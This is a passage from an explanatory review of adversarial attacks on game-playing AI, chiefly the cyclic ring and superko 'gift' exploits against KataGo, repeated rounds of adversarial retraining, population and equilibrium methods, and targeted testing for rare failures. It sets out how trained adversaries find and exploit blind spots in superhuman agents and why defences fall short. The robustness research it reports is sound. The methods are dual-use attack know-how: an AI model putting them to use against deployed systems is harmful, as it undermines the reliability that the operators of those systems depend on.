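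KataGo's processing of rings and non-rings clearly separates at layer 26, but the error may begin earlier. The researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. When both networks were given the same ring, their activity began to differ gradually after about layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that layer 26 may show the effects of the problem more than its source.

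The pattern at layer 26 doesn't look much like a liberty count either. A count should be tied to the stones of a particular group, but these channels change across the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. They may instead carry a general judgement, such as which player is ahead, that the network based on an earlier mistake.

A direct test would look for running totals in the earlier layers, change them and see whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changed too. Researchers have used similar methods on other questions. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identified a very small set of components in Leela Zero that cause its judgement of ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studied how a chess network represents future positions, partly through activation patching,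 which copies activity from one run of a network into another to see what changes.

No published study seems to have applied these methods to the ring flaw. In the *Go has been un-solved* discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, mentioned a group that looked at a problem related to liberty counting but didn't get very far. Du still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. Wu's hypothesis explains the network's behaviour well, but nobody has yet observed the counting itself.

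### A network that can see the whole board at once

If the error comes from convolutional layers passing information only between neighbours, a network without that limit should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. Each of its layers can combine information from any two points, however far apart. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the flaw from KataGo's games.

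The new program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker when both used the same amount of computation per move. But the researchers estimated that with 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that it won two of three games against professional players.

It was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack:

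| Opponent | Transformer's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original cyclic adversary, with no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| The same adversary, retrained against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first win rate is low, but the original adversary loses to amateurs and had never played this program, so it is unlikely to have won those games through ordinary Go. Retraining the adversary took less compute than training the transformer. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring when the transformer was using 65,536 visits.

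In one of the retrained adversary's wins, the transformer completed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255. That capture would normally have made the ring safe, but the adversary built a new group inside it and captured the ring at move 335.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the flaw. They are right in that a network can have the flaw without being convolutional. Wu had not predicted otherwise, and had written of transformers, "I genuinely have no idea". The experiment also doesn't rule out repeated counting as the cause. A transformer can pass totals between neighbouring stones too, and training may lead it to use that method because it works for almost every group.

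The transformer was also a fairly limited test of the design. It had 16 layers and was trained with less than 4% of the compute used for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might not have the flaw.

Later work suggests that a network's design makes some difference to how vulnerable it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained rings. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of the games against the convolutional network and 24% of those against the mixed one.

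The mixed network still evaluated rings poorly. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own the ring's points at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error. A network that always predicted 0, the value for complete uncertainty, would score 1. The convolutional network scored 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong, while the mixed network scored 1.07, slightly worse than always predicting 0. The team also didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and retraining made a very large difference against Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

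KataGo now has a transformer version. *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Given Tseng and colleagues' results, this improvement alone is a poor reason to assume that the new networks can judge rings.

### Too few rings, or a wider habit of deep learning?

Convolution doesn't fully explain the failure, which leaves Tseng and colleagues with two possible causes, AlphaZero-style self-play and deep learning more generally. They suspect self-play in particular, because it may have settled into a local equilibrium where the networks evaluate groups in a way that fails for rings.

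Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play, but the purely convolutional network still lost to the cyclic attack most of the time. Large rings are rare in human games, as they are in self-play, so a shortage of examples seems a better explanation for the weakness than self-play itself. The comparison isn't exact, because these networks were much smaller than KataGo's.

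The transformer lost one of its games against professionals after going wrong in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo had trained on hand-built positions to fix this weakness, but the transformer had not. The loss is another hint that self-play leaves similar gaps whatever the network's architecture, though one game is weak evidence and strong human players also find the pattern difficult.

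A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation either, because people rarely see large rings and still handle them. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. The defender can capture the weak group inside the ring before losing the ring. A person who has learned what a liberty is can count each one once, whatever the shape of the group. A network has no such definition and learns whatever method predicts the results of its training games.

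The evidence therefore points to both causes. Deep learning tends to find a method that fits the examples, and the examples contain too few rings to expose the method's fault. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' study, Wu said that self-play explores ordinary races between large groups fairly well, but that what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

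Rings vary in many ways, including size, eyes and the strength of the group inside. Wu expects each adversary to find one or two variations that the network misjudges and keep using them, leaving many others undiscovered. If so, the details of any one adversary's ring reveal little about the underlying flaw.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve rings. It beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits, and they estimate that the network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took about 6% as much compute as training the network.

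The attack depends on the superko rule, which most versions of Go have to stop players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. Under positional superko, a position counts as a repeat if the arrangement of stones is the same. Situational superko also requires that the same player be next to move.

The adversary prepares a place where KataGo has a single stone next to a group that KataGo has all but captured. The attack then takes four turns:

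1. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, leaving the pair with one liberty. This is the gift.
2. The adversary fills that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo needs to capture the stone that the adversary has just played. Doing so would restore the board to how it looked before the gift, so positional superko forbids it, and KataGo has to play elsewhere.
4. The adversary completes a second eye, which makes its "dead" group safe.

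Situational superko would allow the recapture, because the earlier position arose with KataGo to move, while the restored one would have the adversary to move. Even under positional superko, KataGo can escape if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, because the exchange changes the board and makes the recapture legal. Pelrine, who reproduced the attack by hand, played solidly to leave KataGo few threats of this kind.

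In a typical game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary forms an eye at the top of the board, which makes it dangerous to give away more stones there. KataGo gives away two at move 344 and can't recapture, and the adversary's group comes back to life at move 347. KataGo still appears to be winning, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

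The mistake is surprising because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids. But that input covers only the current position. When KataGo evaluates offering the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the network has to predict the problem without the mark. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule, so the rule explains why the move is so damaging but not why KataGo plays it.

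In the *Beyond the Board* discussion, Wu reported that the network's raw predictions for these positions did not change with the superko rule, even though the rule decides whether KataGo can recapture. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games where the order of moves makes them harmless. The network has apparently learned that the shape is safe without learning the one order of moves that makes it unsafe.

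The adversary did much worse against several other recent KataGo networks than against the December 2023 network. But Wu found that older networks also misevaluated the adversary's positions. The flaw therefore seems to be widespread, although the adversary's method of steering the game into those positions is suited to the December 2023 network.

### Why search helps more against the gift

The ring and the gift exploit the same kind of weakness. In each case, the network seems to rely on a shortcut that Wu estimates is right more than 99.9% of the time, and the adversary steers the game towards the exceptions. An ordinary opponent has no reason to aim for them, because that means playing badly for most of the game.

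The two flaws differ in how far ahead KataGo must look to notice its mistake. Wu describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. A search that follows the gift, the capture and the attempted recapture reaches a position where the rules forbid KataGo's next move. With a ring, the capture can lie eight or more moves ahead.

Pelrine's results against the December 2023 network show the same difference. Pelrine beat it with a ring when it used 4,096 visits, but managed the gift attack only when it used one. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift, even though Pelrine had prepared the right shapes. The researchers suspect that the trained adversary also balances the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that the gift looks attractive but KataGo doesn't examine it closely. This balancing is hard for a person to see or copy.

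The explanation of the gift has also been tested more directly than the one based on double counting. Wu changed the superko rule without moving the stones, and the network's predictions stayed the same. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to switch the suspected double counting on and off.

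## Whether retraining removes the flaw

A developer who finds an adversary can train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They held the adversary's policy fixed and trained the runner with the same algorithm and settings as in the original attack.

One runner retrained only against the adversary. A second retrained against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. Both learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%.

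Retraining also made the runners worse against ordinary blockers. The runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed training kept most of its skill, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features of its opponent that are useful in normal play but easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, a runner that stops relying on them loses some of its skill against ordinary opponents.

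The team then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner, so going back to the earlier version would not protect a developer from them. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones won by lying on the ground and tripping it.

Gleave and colleagues take some encouragement from this, because the retrained runners seem to resist attacks that work by confusing them. Physically blocking the runner is also closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one game and one further round of attack. In Go, where researchers ran many more rounds, the same kind of attack kept coming back.

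### Ring positions in KataGo's training

A hand-written rule stopped the pass attack, but nobody has found a comparable rule for rings. Wu instead changed KataGo's training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. Go players online kept finding other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added those, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

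Retraining worked against the original adversary. A KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website. The adversary had won every game against the undefended network, which also played without search. Tseng and colleagues report that the training eventually produced a network that never lost to this adversary.

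An adaptive attack, in which the adversary trains further against the defended network, gave very different results:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
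| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

All of these adversaries win by capturing a ring. The original adversary built its ring in a corner of the board, the May 2023 adversary moved it to the middle of one side, and the May 2024 adversary made it longer and larger. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings in its training positions without learning to judge rings in general.

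The adversaries' win rates rise in the last three rows, but the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training and the networks differ in design, so the rise doesn't show that ring training made KataGo worse. The figures also give no sign that another year of the same training was removing the flaw. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network, one with rings and one with the gift attack. Tseng and colleagues still beat the May network with a ring.

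Training the May 2024 adversary took 3,671 V100 days in total, only about 9% of the compute used to train KataGo. Of those days, 3,378 had gone into the May 2023 adversary from which it started. An attacker who already had the older adversary would have needed only another 293 days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute.

Comparing the attack with KataGo's whole training also overstates the effort put into defence, because nearly all of that training was ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo used about 18,400 V100 days between the last network without ring training and the May 2024 network. If 0.3% of games had started from ring positions throughout, ring practice would account for only about 55 of those days. KataGo's results therefore leave open whether much more ring practice would work.

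### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested a larger dose in a contest they call iterated adversarial training. They began with the June 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as its opponent. Each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. **Train the victim.** It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
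2. **Train the adversary.** It continues from the previous round and plays against a frozen copy of the new victim. The researchers stop when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it reaches its compute limit.

The self-play games preserve the victim's general skill. The victim learns less from a game against the adversary than from one that starts at a well-chosen position, but nobody has to understand the attack or write positions by hand. This makes the method easier to use outside Go.

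Each victim learned to stop the adversary it trained against, and with 256 visits it soon won more than 95% of their games. But it rarely reached 100%, despite the adversary's weak play, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. The victims also kept their defences against the adversaries of earlier rounds, probably because games from those rounds were still in their training data.

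The adversaries could still beat the retrained victims. The final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier adversaries in the series took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat every victim in the series, even when the victims searched a lot. The victims from rounds five, six and eight had looked robust because the adversaries in those rounds did rather poorly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds could easily have concluded that the defence worked.

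The contest also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games. By the Elo formula, that win rate puts the final victim about 115 points lower, still well above the best human players at that level of search.

### Adversaries from outside the contest

The final adversary came from the same series as the ones the victim had trained against, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries separately from that series. One started from the early, non-cyclic stage of the original attack and trained directly against the final victim. This imitates an attacker who has access to the finished program but has never seen the versions in between.

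The adversary still learned to capture rings. The rings are long, and the adversary leaves many of its own stones one move away from capture. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5% as much compute as the victim's. Without any search of its own, it won 13%.

The nine rounds of defence hardly slowed the attacker at low search. After 500 V100 GPU-days of training, the new adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended network.

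The defence held up far better at 4,096 visits, where the new adversary won only 4% of games and stopped improving after 1,401 V100 GPU-days of training. The other separately trained adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed when the victim searched much more. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the undefended network at low search, it soon learned to beat it at high search too.

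Whether the defence worked therefore depends on how much the victim searches. At 512 visits, where the victim probably still plays above human level, a newcomer can beat it with little compute. At 4,096 visits, neither newcomer could. The contest's final adversary could, but it had used about five times as much compute as the newcomer that won 4%.

### What the defences gained

Robustness has no single agreed meaning in Go, so Tseng and colleagues defined three standards for it.

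| Standard | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human robustness | Does the program avoid losing games that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over at the right moment? | No defended program met it |
| Training-compute robustness | How much compute does it take to train a winning adversary? | More than before in several tests, but still less than the victim's training |
| Inference-compute robustness | Can the program overcome the weakness efficiently by searching more? | Some improvement, especially against the separately trained adversaries |

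Under the human standard, an imaginary observer who knows where the program will go wrong chooses when a person should correct it. Otherwise the person would have to predict the program's mistakes as well as correct them. The person gets no hint about the right move and must be able to find it consistently and on purpose. By this standard, the defended networks still fail badly, because amateurs can handle rings that the networks misjudge.

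The defences do stop a fixed attack, and they need less compute than the attack did. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims.

Defenders don't necessarily have the advantage. They have to train attacks as well as the victim, and each round protects the victim mainly against the variations it has seen, so an attacker has to find only one that the defenders missed. The rounds added about 6,600 V100 days of compute to the training of the final victim. The separately trained adversary that beat it at 512 visits took about a fifth of that.

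Tseng and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to find attacks with less computation, so that the victim can train against many more of them. Latent adversarial training could do this by disturbing the activations inside the victim's network instead of searching for real moves that cause a mistake. The other is to improve how well the victim generalises, so that practice with a few rings prepares it for the rest. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while an attacker trains against it. The attacker would then no longer have a fixed target, but the developer would be unable to test a final version before releasing it.

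### Too many kinds of ring

Wu attributes these repeated attacks to the variety of rings, which is too great for a few adversaries to cover. Rings differ in their size, their eyes, the strength of the group inside, and whether they are racing to capture another group outside. The number of liberties each group has also matters, and a ring can contain another ring.

Each feature multiplies the number of possible kinds of ring. In a hypothetical case with eight features and three possible values for each, there would be 3^8 = 6,561 kinds. The final victim in the contest trained against nine adversaries. If each had used two kinds of ring, the victim would have practised against at most 18.

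A network that generalised well wouldn't need training on all 6,561 cases. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu contrasts KataGo with people, who often grasp the main idea after a few examples.

A network may even learn the wrong lesson from ordinary games. In Go, a false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both of the group's eyes look false, yet the group is alive. People also get this wrong at first. A network that has learned a similar rule gets the right answer in almost every game, so to correct it, a small share of ring games has to outweigh a very large number of games that reinforce the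 rule.

Wu told Go Magic that adding positions by hand works "mostly okay". KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of features will still cause a mistake. He also spent months training a network specially for the much smaller 9-by-9 board, using many positions that KataGo had misjudged. The network improved a lot, but many of its evaluations still looked doubtful.

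The results of Wu and of Tseng and colleagues can both be right, because a network can judge nearly all known ring positions correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary that steers every game towards one of the exceptions.

### A decoder with a new weak point

The same pattern appears outside games, in quantum error correction. Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they store each unit of information across several physical parts and repeatedly check those parts. A decoder reads the results of these checks, called the syndrome, and works out whether an error has changed the stored information. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a neural-network decoder trained on data from a Google experiment.

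The syndrome in this experiment has just eight bits, from four locations at two times. The attacker starts with a syndrome that the decoder correctly classifies as "no error" and flips bits one at a time. After each flip, its reward is

r = P(after) − P(before),

where P is the decoder's estimated probability of an error. If a flip raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.7, the attacker earns 0.5 and has also succeeded, because the estimate has passed 0.5.

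The attacker succeeded on 91.2% of test cases and needed an average of 1.02 flips. It nearly always flipped the same bit, which came from one location at the later of the two times. Ikeda then retrained the decoder on the original data plus the altered syndromes, which were labelled "no error". The old attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, and successful attacks through the weak bit fell by 96%.

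A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired decoder, found the main weak point in a different location. Ikeda doesn't report the new attacker's overall success rate, so the result doesn't show how much safer the decoder became, and the new weakness may be less serious than the old one.

Some of the attacks may not have exposed mistakes. Eight bits allow only 256 syndromes, so flipping one bit often produces a syndrome that could also arise naturally, perhaps from a real error. "Error" might then be the best answer for the altered syndrome, even though the original came from an error-free run, and retraining would teach the decoder to ignore useful evidence. This could be one reason its accuracy on unaltered data fell from about 96% to 94.5%, a considerable loss given that always answering "no error" would be right about 92% of the time.

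Ikeda's attacker also edits the decoder's input directly, which an adversarial policy cannot do. The study is useful as a small, clear example of a repair that moves a weakness elsewhere, but it adds little evidence about agents that face an opponent in a shared world.

### Training against a population

In all these cases, the victim trained against one adversary at a time. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues had proposed a broader defence, in which developers keep adding new agents to a pool of opponents and train each agent against a fixed opponent for a long time, so that it can find weaknesses that ordinary self-play misses. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave studied population-based training as a way to reduce exploitability, and Tseng and colleagues call such approaches promising.

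Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) is a systematic version of this idea. It keeps a pool of policies and works out the equilibrium of a simplified game in which each player may only choose a policy from the pool. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds it to the pool and repeats. Rock-paper-scissors shows how the pool grows:

| Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response to add |
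|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | None does better |

Plain self-play can repeat this cycle forever. PSRO stops cycling because it keeps older policies in the pool, and a policy has to do well against a mixture of them.

In a large game, each addition to the pool is as hard to find as an adversarial policy. *DiffFP* notes that developers with a limited budget have to cut each round of training short, which fills the pool with half-trained policies. Training each one from scratch soon takes too much compute, and larger pools bring diminishing returns. In Go, training 20 opponents like the original cyclic adversary would take more compute than all the training of the May 2024 KataGo network.

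Recent results from training with populations of agents are mixed. League training did little to protect Ding's Street Fighter agents from newly trained opponents, although a larger league with more training might have done better.

*DiffFP* reports better results from another approach, a form of fictitious play for continuous movements such as steering. After round k, it updates the agent's average policy by the rule

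new average = k/(k + 1) × old average + 1/(k + 1) × best response.

In round nine, for example, the new best response gets a tenth of the weight and the earlier average keeps nine tenths. The method finds each best response with a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into an action. This kind of policy can keep several good actions available, such as passing a rival on the left or the right, while a standard policy tends to settle on one.

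In simulated racing and simple games between moving points, agents trained with the method came close to equilibrium and had success rates averaging up to 30 times those of ordinary reinforcement learning. These games are much simpler than Go, so the results support the principle but don't show that the method would be practical for KataGo.

### Methods that aim for equilibrium

Some training methods aim directly for an equilibrium policy. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done better. Programs based on it have beaten professional poker players. *DiffFP* describes extending the method to complex games with continuous actions as an open problem.

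DeepNash, a 2022 program, aims for equilibrium in Stratego, a board game where players can't see what each other's pieces are. It learns through self-play but is penalised for moving too far from a reference policy. The penalty reduces the cycling that plain self-play can fall into. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so Go's size alone doesn't rule out such methods. They suggest that DeepNash or PSRO might discover something like the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness.

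A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the program learned from 163 million games against itself and uses a second network to estimate what the hidden pieces are, which lets it search likely situations.

Ataraxos's results in its 20 games against Niemeijer are impressive evidence of strength, but weak evidence about how exploitable it is. Niemeijer was trying to win by good play, while an adversary can use millions of games to look for a single flaw. KataGo was also far stronger than any human when the cyclic attack beat it. A comparable test of Ataraxos would be to freeze the program and train a new opponent against it.

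Rudolph and colleagues found that, in small games with hidden information, methods from game theory do not always beat well-tuned ordinary training. Using such methods to remove the flaw is a reasonable proposal, but no one seems to have published an experiment in which they trained a Go program with PSRO or DeepNash's method and then attacked it as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo.

### KataGo since May 2024

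KataGo's developers still fix individual weaknesses. Nate Morse told Lantz in 2026 that members of an online computer Go community look for positions that KataGo misreads and like to train it on them. The positions are usually very complicated fights over whether a group lives or dies.

KataGo's networks have also grown since the one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, which dates from May 2024 and has 18 blocks of layers with 384 channels each. The first network of a larger, 28-block design appeared on KataGo's training site that same month. A network with 40 blocks and 768 channels followed in April 2026 and became the strongest one with a reliable rating.

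KataGo then added experimental support for training transformers, according to its release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026. The next major release, that summer, added full support, and its notes described transformers as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei moved its analysis service to the strongest transformer network within about a week of that network's release.

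No published test seems to have trained an adversary against any of these newer networks, so the May 2024 network is the latest version of KataGo with a known published attack. Greater strength is a poor substitute for such a test, and so is a good record against the old adversaries, since even the May 2023 network could beat them without search. Retraining an existing adversary for the last such test took 293 V100 days, though a larger victim network would require more compute for each training game.

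## Why ordinary testing misses these flaws

Suppose a Go program loses whenever a certain position arises, and the position arises in 0.1% of normal games. The flaw can lower the program's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer who plays 1,000 test games has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing the position. It takes about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

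Seeing the flaw once in 1,000 games may not help much. A program that wins 90% of its games will lose about 100 of them, and a loss caused by the flaw looks like the rest. The measured win rate also has a standard error of about 0.95 points over 1,000 games, so chance moves it far more than the flaw does. Large rings are at least this rare in normal Go. An adversary, however, creates the position on purpose, and if it succeeds in 97% of games, the first game will probably expose the flaw.

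*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. After training, the agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester needs roughly 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training.

The team therefore trained a second network to predict, from the humanoid's starting posture, how likely it was to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so the team trained it on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The tester draws many starting postures at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls. Across five agents, the method needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, while random testing needed 110,000. In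 a driving simulator, the medians were 5 and 1,000. The method relies on early and late versions failing in similar ways, so it could easily miss a flaw that appeared only near the end of training.

### What a winning adversary measures

An adversary's score is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but a strong player's score can fall much further below the true value. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, then matched it with a nearly perfect player. A trained adversary won 93% of what a best response could have won against the agent, but the nearly perfect player won only 30%, because equilibrium play does little to punish mistakes.

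In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues say this adversary won 90% of its games when the replica did no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

Ordinary tests had not revealed the flaw. In an early version of the study, the replica's network, playing without search, won every game against two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The adversary still learned to beat the replica at every search setting the team tried, though learning took much longer when the replica searched more.

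Like the pass attack on KataGo, this exploit depends on how dead stones are treated. It also shows how search can fail to correct a network's mistakes. The replica's network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it until the end of the game, when the network valued it as a certain win. In one case, more search lowered that value to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the replica passed anyway.

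### Solly and the Street Fighter agents

Liar's Poker is a bluffing game in which each player holds a private hand of digits. Players take turns to raise the current bid or challenge it. A bid of "four 2s" means that all the hands together contain at least four 2s. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play small versions of the game. Their training method, which aims for an equilibrium, was also used for DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego.

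In the smallest version, two players each hold three digits, and every digit is 1, 2 or 3. The last column below gives Solly's winnings with their standard error.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model | 1,000 | 60% | $19 ± $3 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 1,000 | 55% | $9 ± $3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± $10 |
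| Trained adversary | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± $3 |

A hundred hands against people could not have revealed a weakness of this size, because the standard error over that many hands is nearly as large as the adversary's advantage. The adversary that exploited it was a small network trained for a million steps. Solly is a small-scale example of training that aimed for equilibrium but left a modest, clear exploit. Whether such training would also leave one in Go remains an open question.

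Dewey and colleagues also tested Solly in a three-player game. They trained a separate adversary for each seat to play against two copies of Solly. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the adversaries earned about 1 unit per round (winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2). Against the most trained versions, they earned about 0.25. A much larger adversary network did no better, though the team calls its figures a lower bound. The three-player figure is harder to interpret because, with three players, even an equilibrium policy has no guarantee against losing.

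The Street Fighter results in Ding's thesis first appeared in *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which compared several ways of testing the same kind of agent. Success against the game's built-in opponents was a poor guide to how an agent would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. One agent beat each of the built-in characters almost every time and finished the whole single-player game in more than 60% of attempts, better than people with hours of practice. But when the researchers froze a similar agent that had trained only against the hardest built-in opponent, and trained a new opponent against it, the new opponent won 99% of the time.

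Li and colleagues also had people look for exploits, because a learning algorithm may miss some that people would find. They did well with the simple mix of defence and low kicks described earlier. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, a 2026 paper on the same game, proposes a less demanding test, which is to train opponents that must hold each chosen action for an excessively long time. An agent that loses to such a clumsy opponent would have a serious flaw, but the paper leaves the test to future work.

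### When a search finds nothing

A failed search for flaws is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the adversary may have got stuck or trained too little. For example, Timbers and colleagues' adversary failed to beat a chess program that Stockfish, a standard off-the-shelf opponent, could beat. When the chess program searched through possible moves, it could beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, and its network alone lost to the weakest level. Three separate training runs of the adversary gave similar results, presumably because each adversary lacked early wins to learn from.

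Timbers and colleagues also tried their method on simple players in a large version of hold'em poker, where the best possible result is known. Against a player who always calls, the trained adversary found only 69% of the available winnings. An older method with hand-written poker knowledge found 99%, because it assumes opponents will always call. Against a player who acts at random, the trained adversary found 99% and the older method 65%. How much a failed search proves therefore depends on whether the method suits the victim, and a tester usually doesn't know in advance whether it does.

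A sensible precaution is to try the search method first on an agent with a known flaw. If it finds that flaw, its failure to find flaws in other agents is stronger evidence that they have none.

### Searching for positions instead of opponents

An adversary has to learn a whole way of playing, and each training run tends to settle on one exploit. A tester can instead look for situations where the agent plays badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called MADRID. The paper tests TiZero, a program that controls ten players in a simulated football game and had trained for 45 days.

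MADRID sets up positions for 20 players and the ball, then lets the game run for 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Conceding a goal from one of these positions doesn't necessarily show a mistake, since any team might have conceded. The method therefore compares TiZero with another policy that starts in the same position:

estimated regret = V(other policy, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

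V is 1 if the first team named scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. If an older version of TiZero scores against the current one from some position, but neither side scores when the current version plays itself from there, the estimated regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If the current version instead concedes against itself, the estimated regret is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The other policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the game's three built-in bots. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each position to the cell containing the ball. For each cell and each of these policies, it stores the position with the highest regret found so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and keeps the new position if it has higher regret than the one already stored for that cell and policy.

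TiZero did better than the other policies on random positions, so random testing would not have revealed its flaws. After the search, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions. TiZero passed to team-mates who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and mostly tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one position, a single attacker ran slowly past three defenders and scored.

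An opponent could try running slowly in any match. The own goals are harder to judge. They are real mistakes, because weaker policies did well from the same positions, but MADRID placed the players there, and an opponent might never be able to create those positions. The football game is also partly random, and MADRID scores each position by averaging only four plays, then keeps the positions with the highest scores. Some were probably kept because of luck, so a tester should replay them before treating them as flaws.

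Newer tools make such searches easier to set up. The open-source program Gimitest (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) wraps around a simulator and lets the tester change the starting conditions, the physics or what the agent observes. The tester supplies the search method, and Gimitest runs the tests and records the results.

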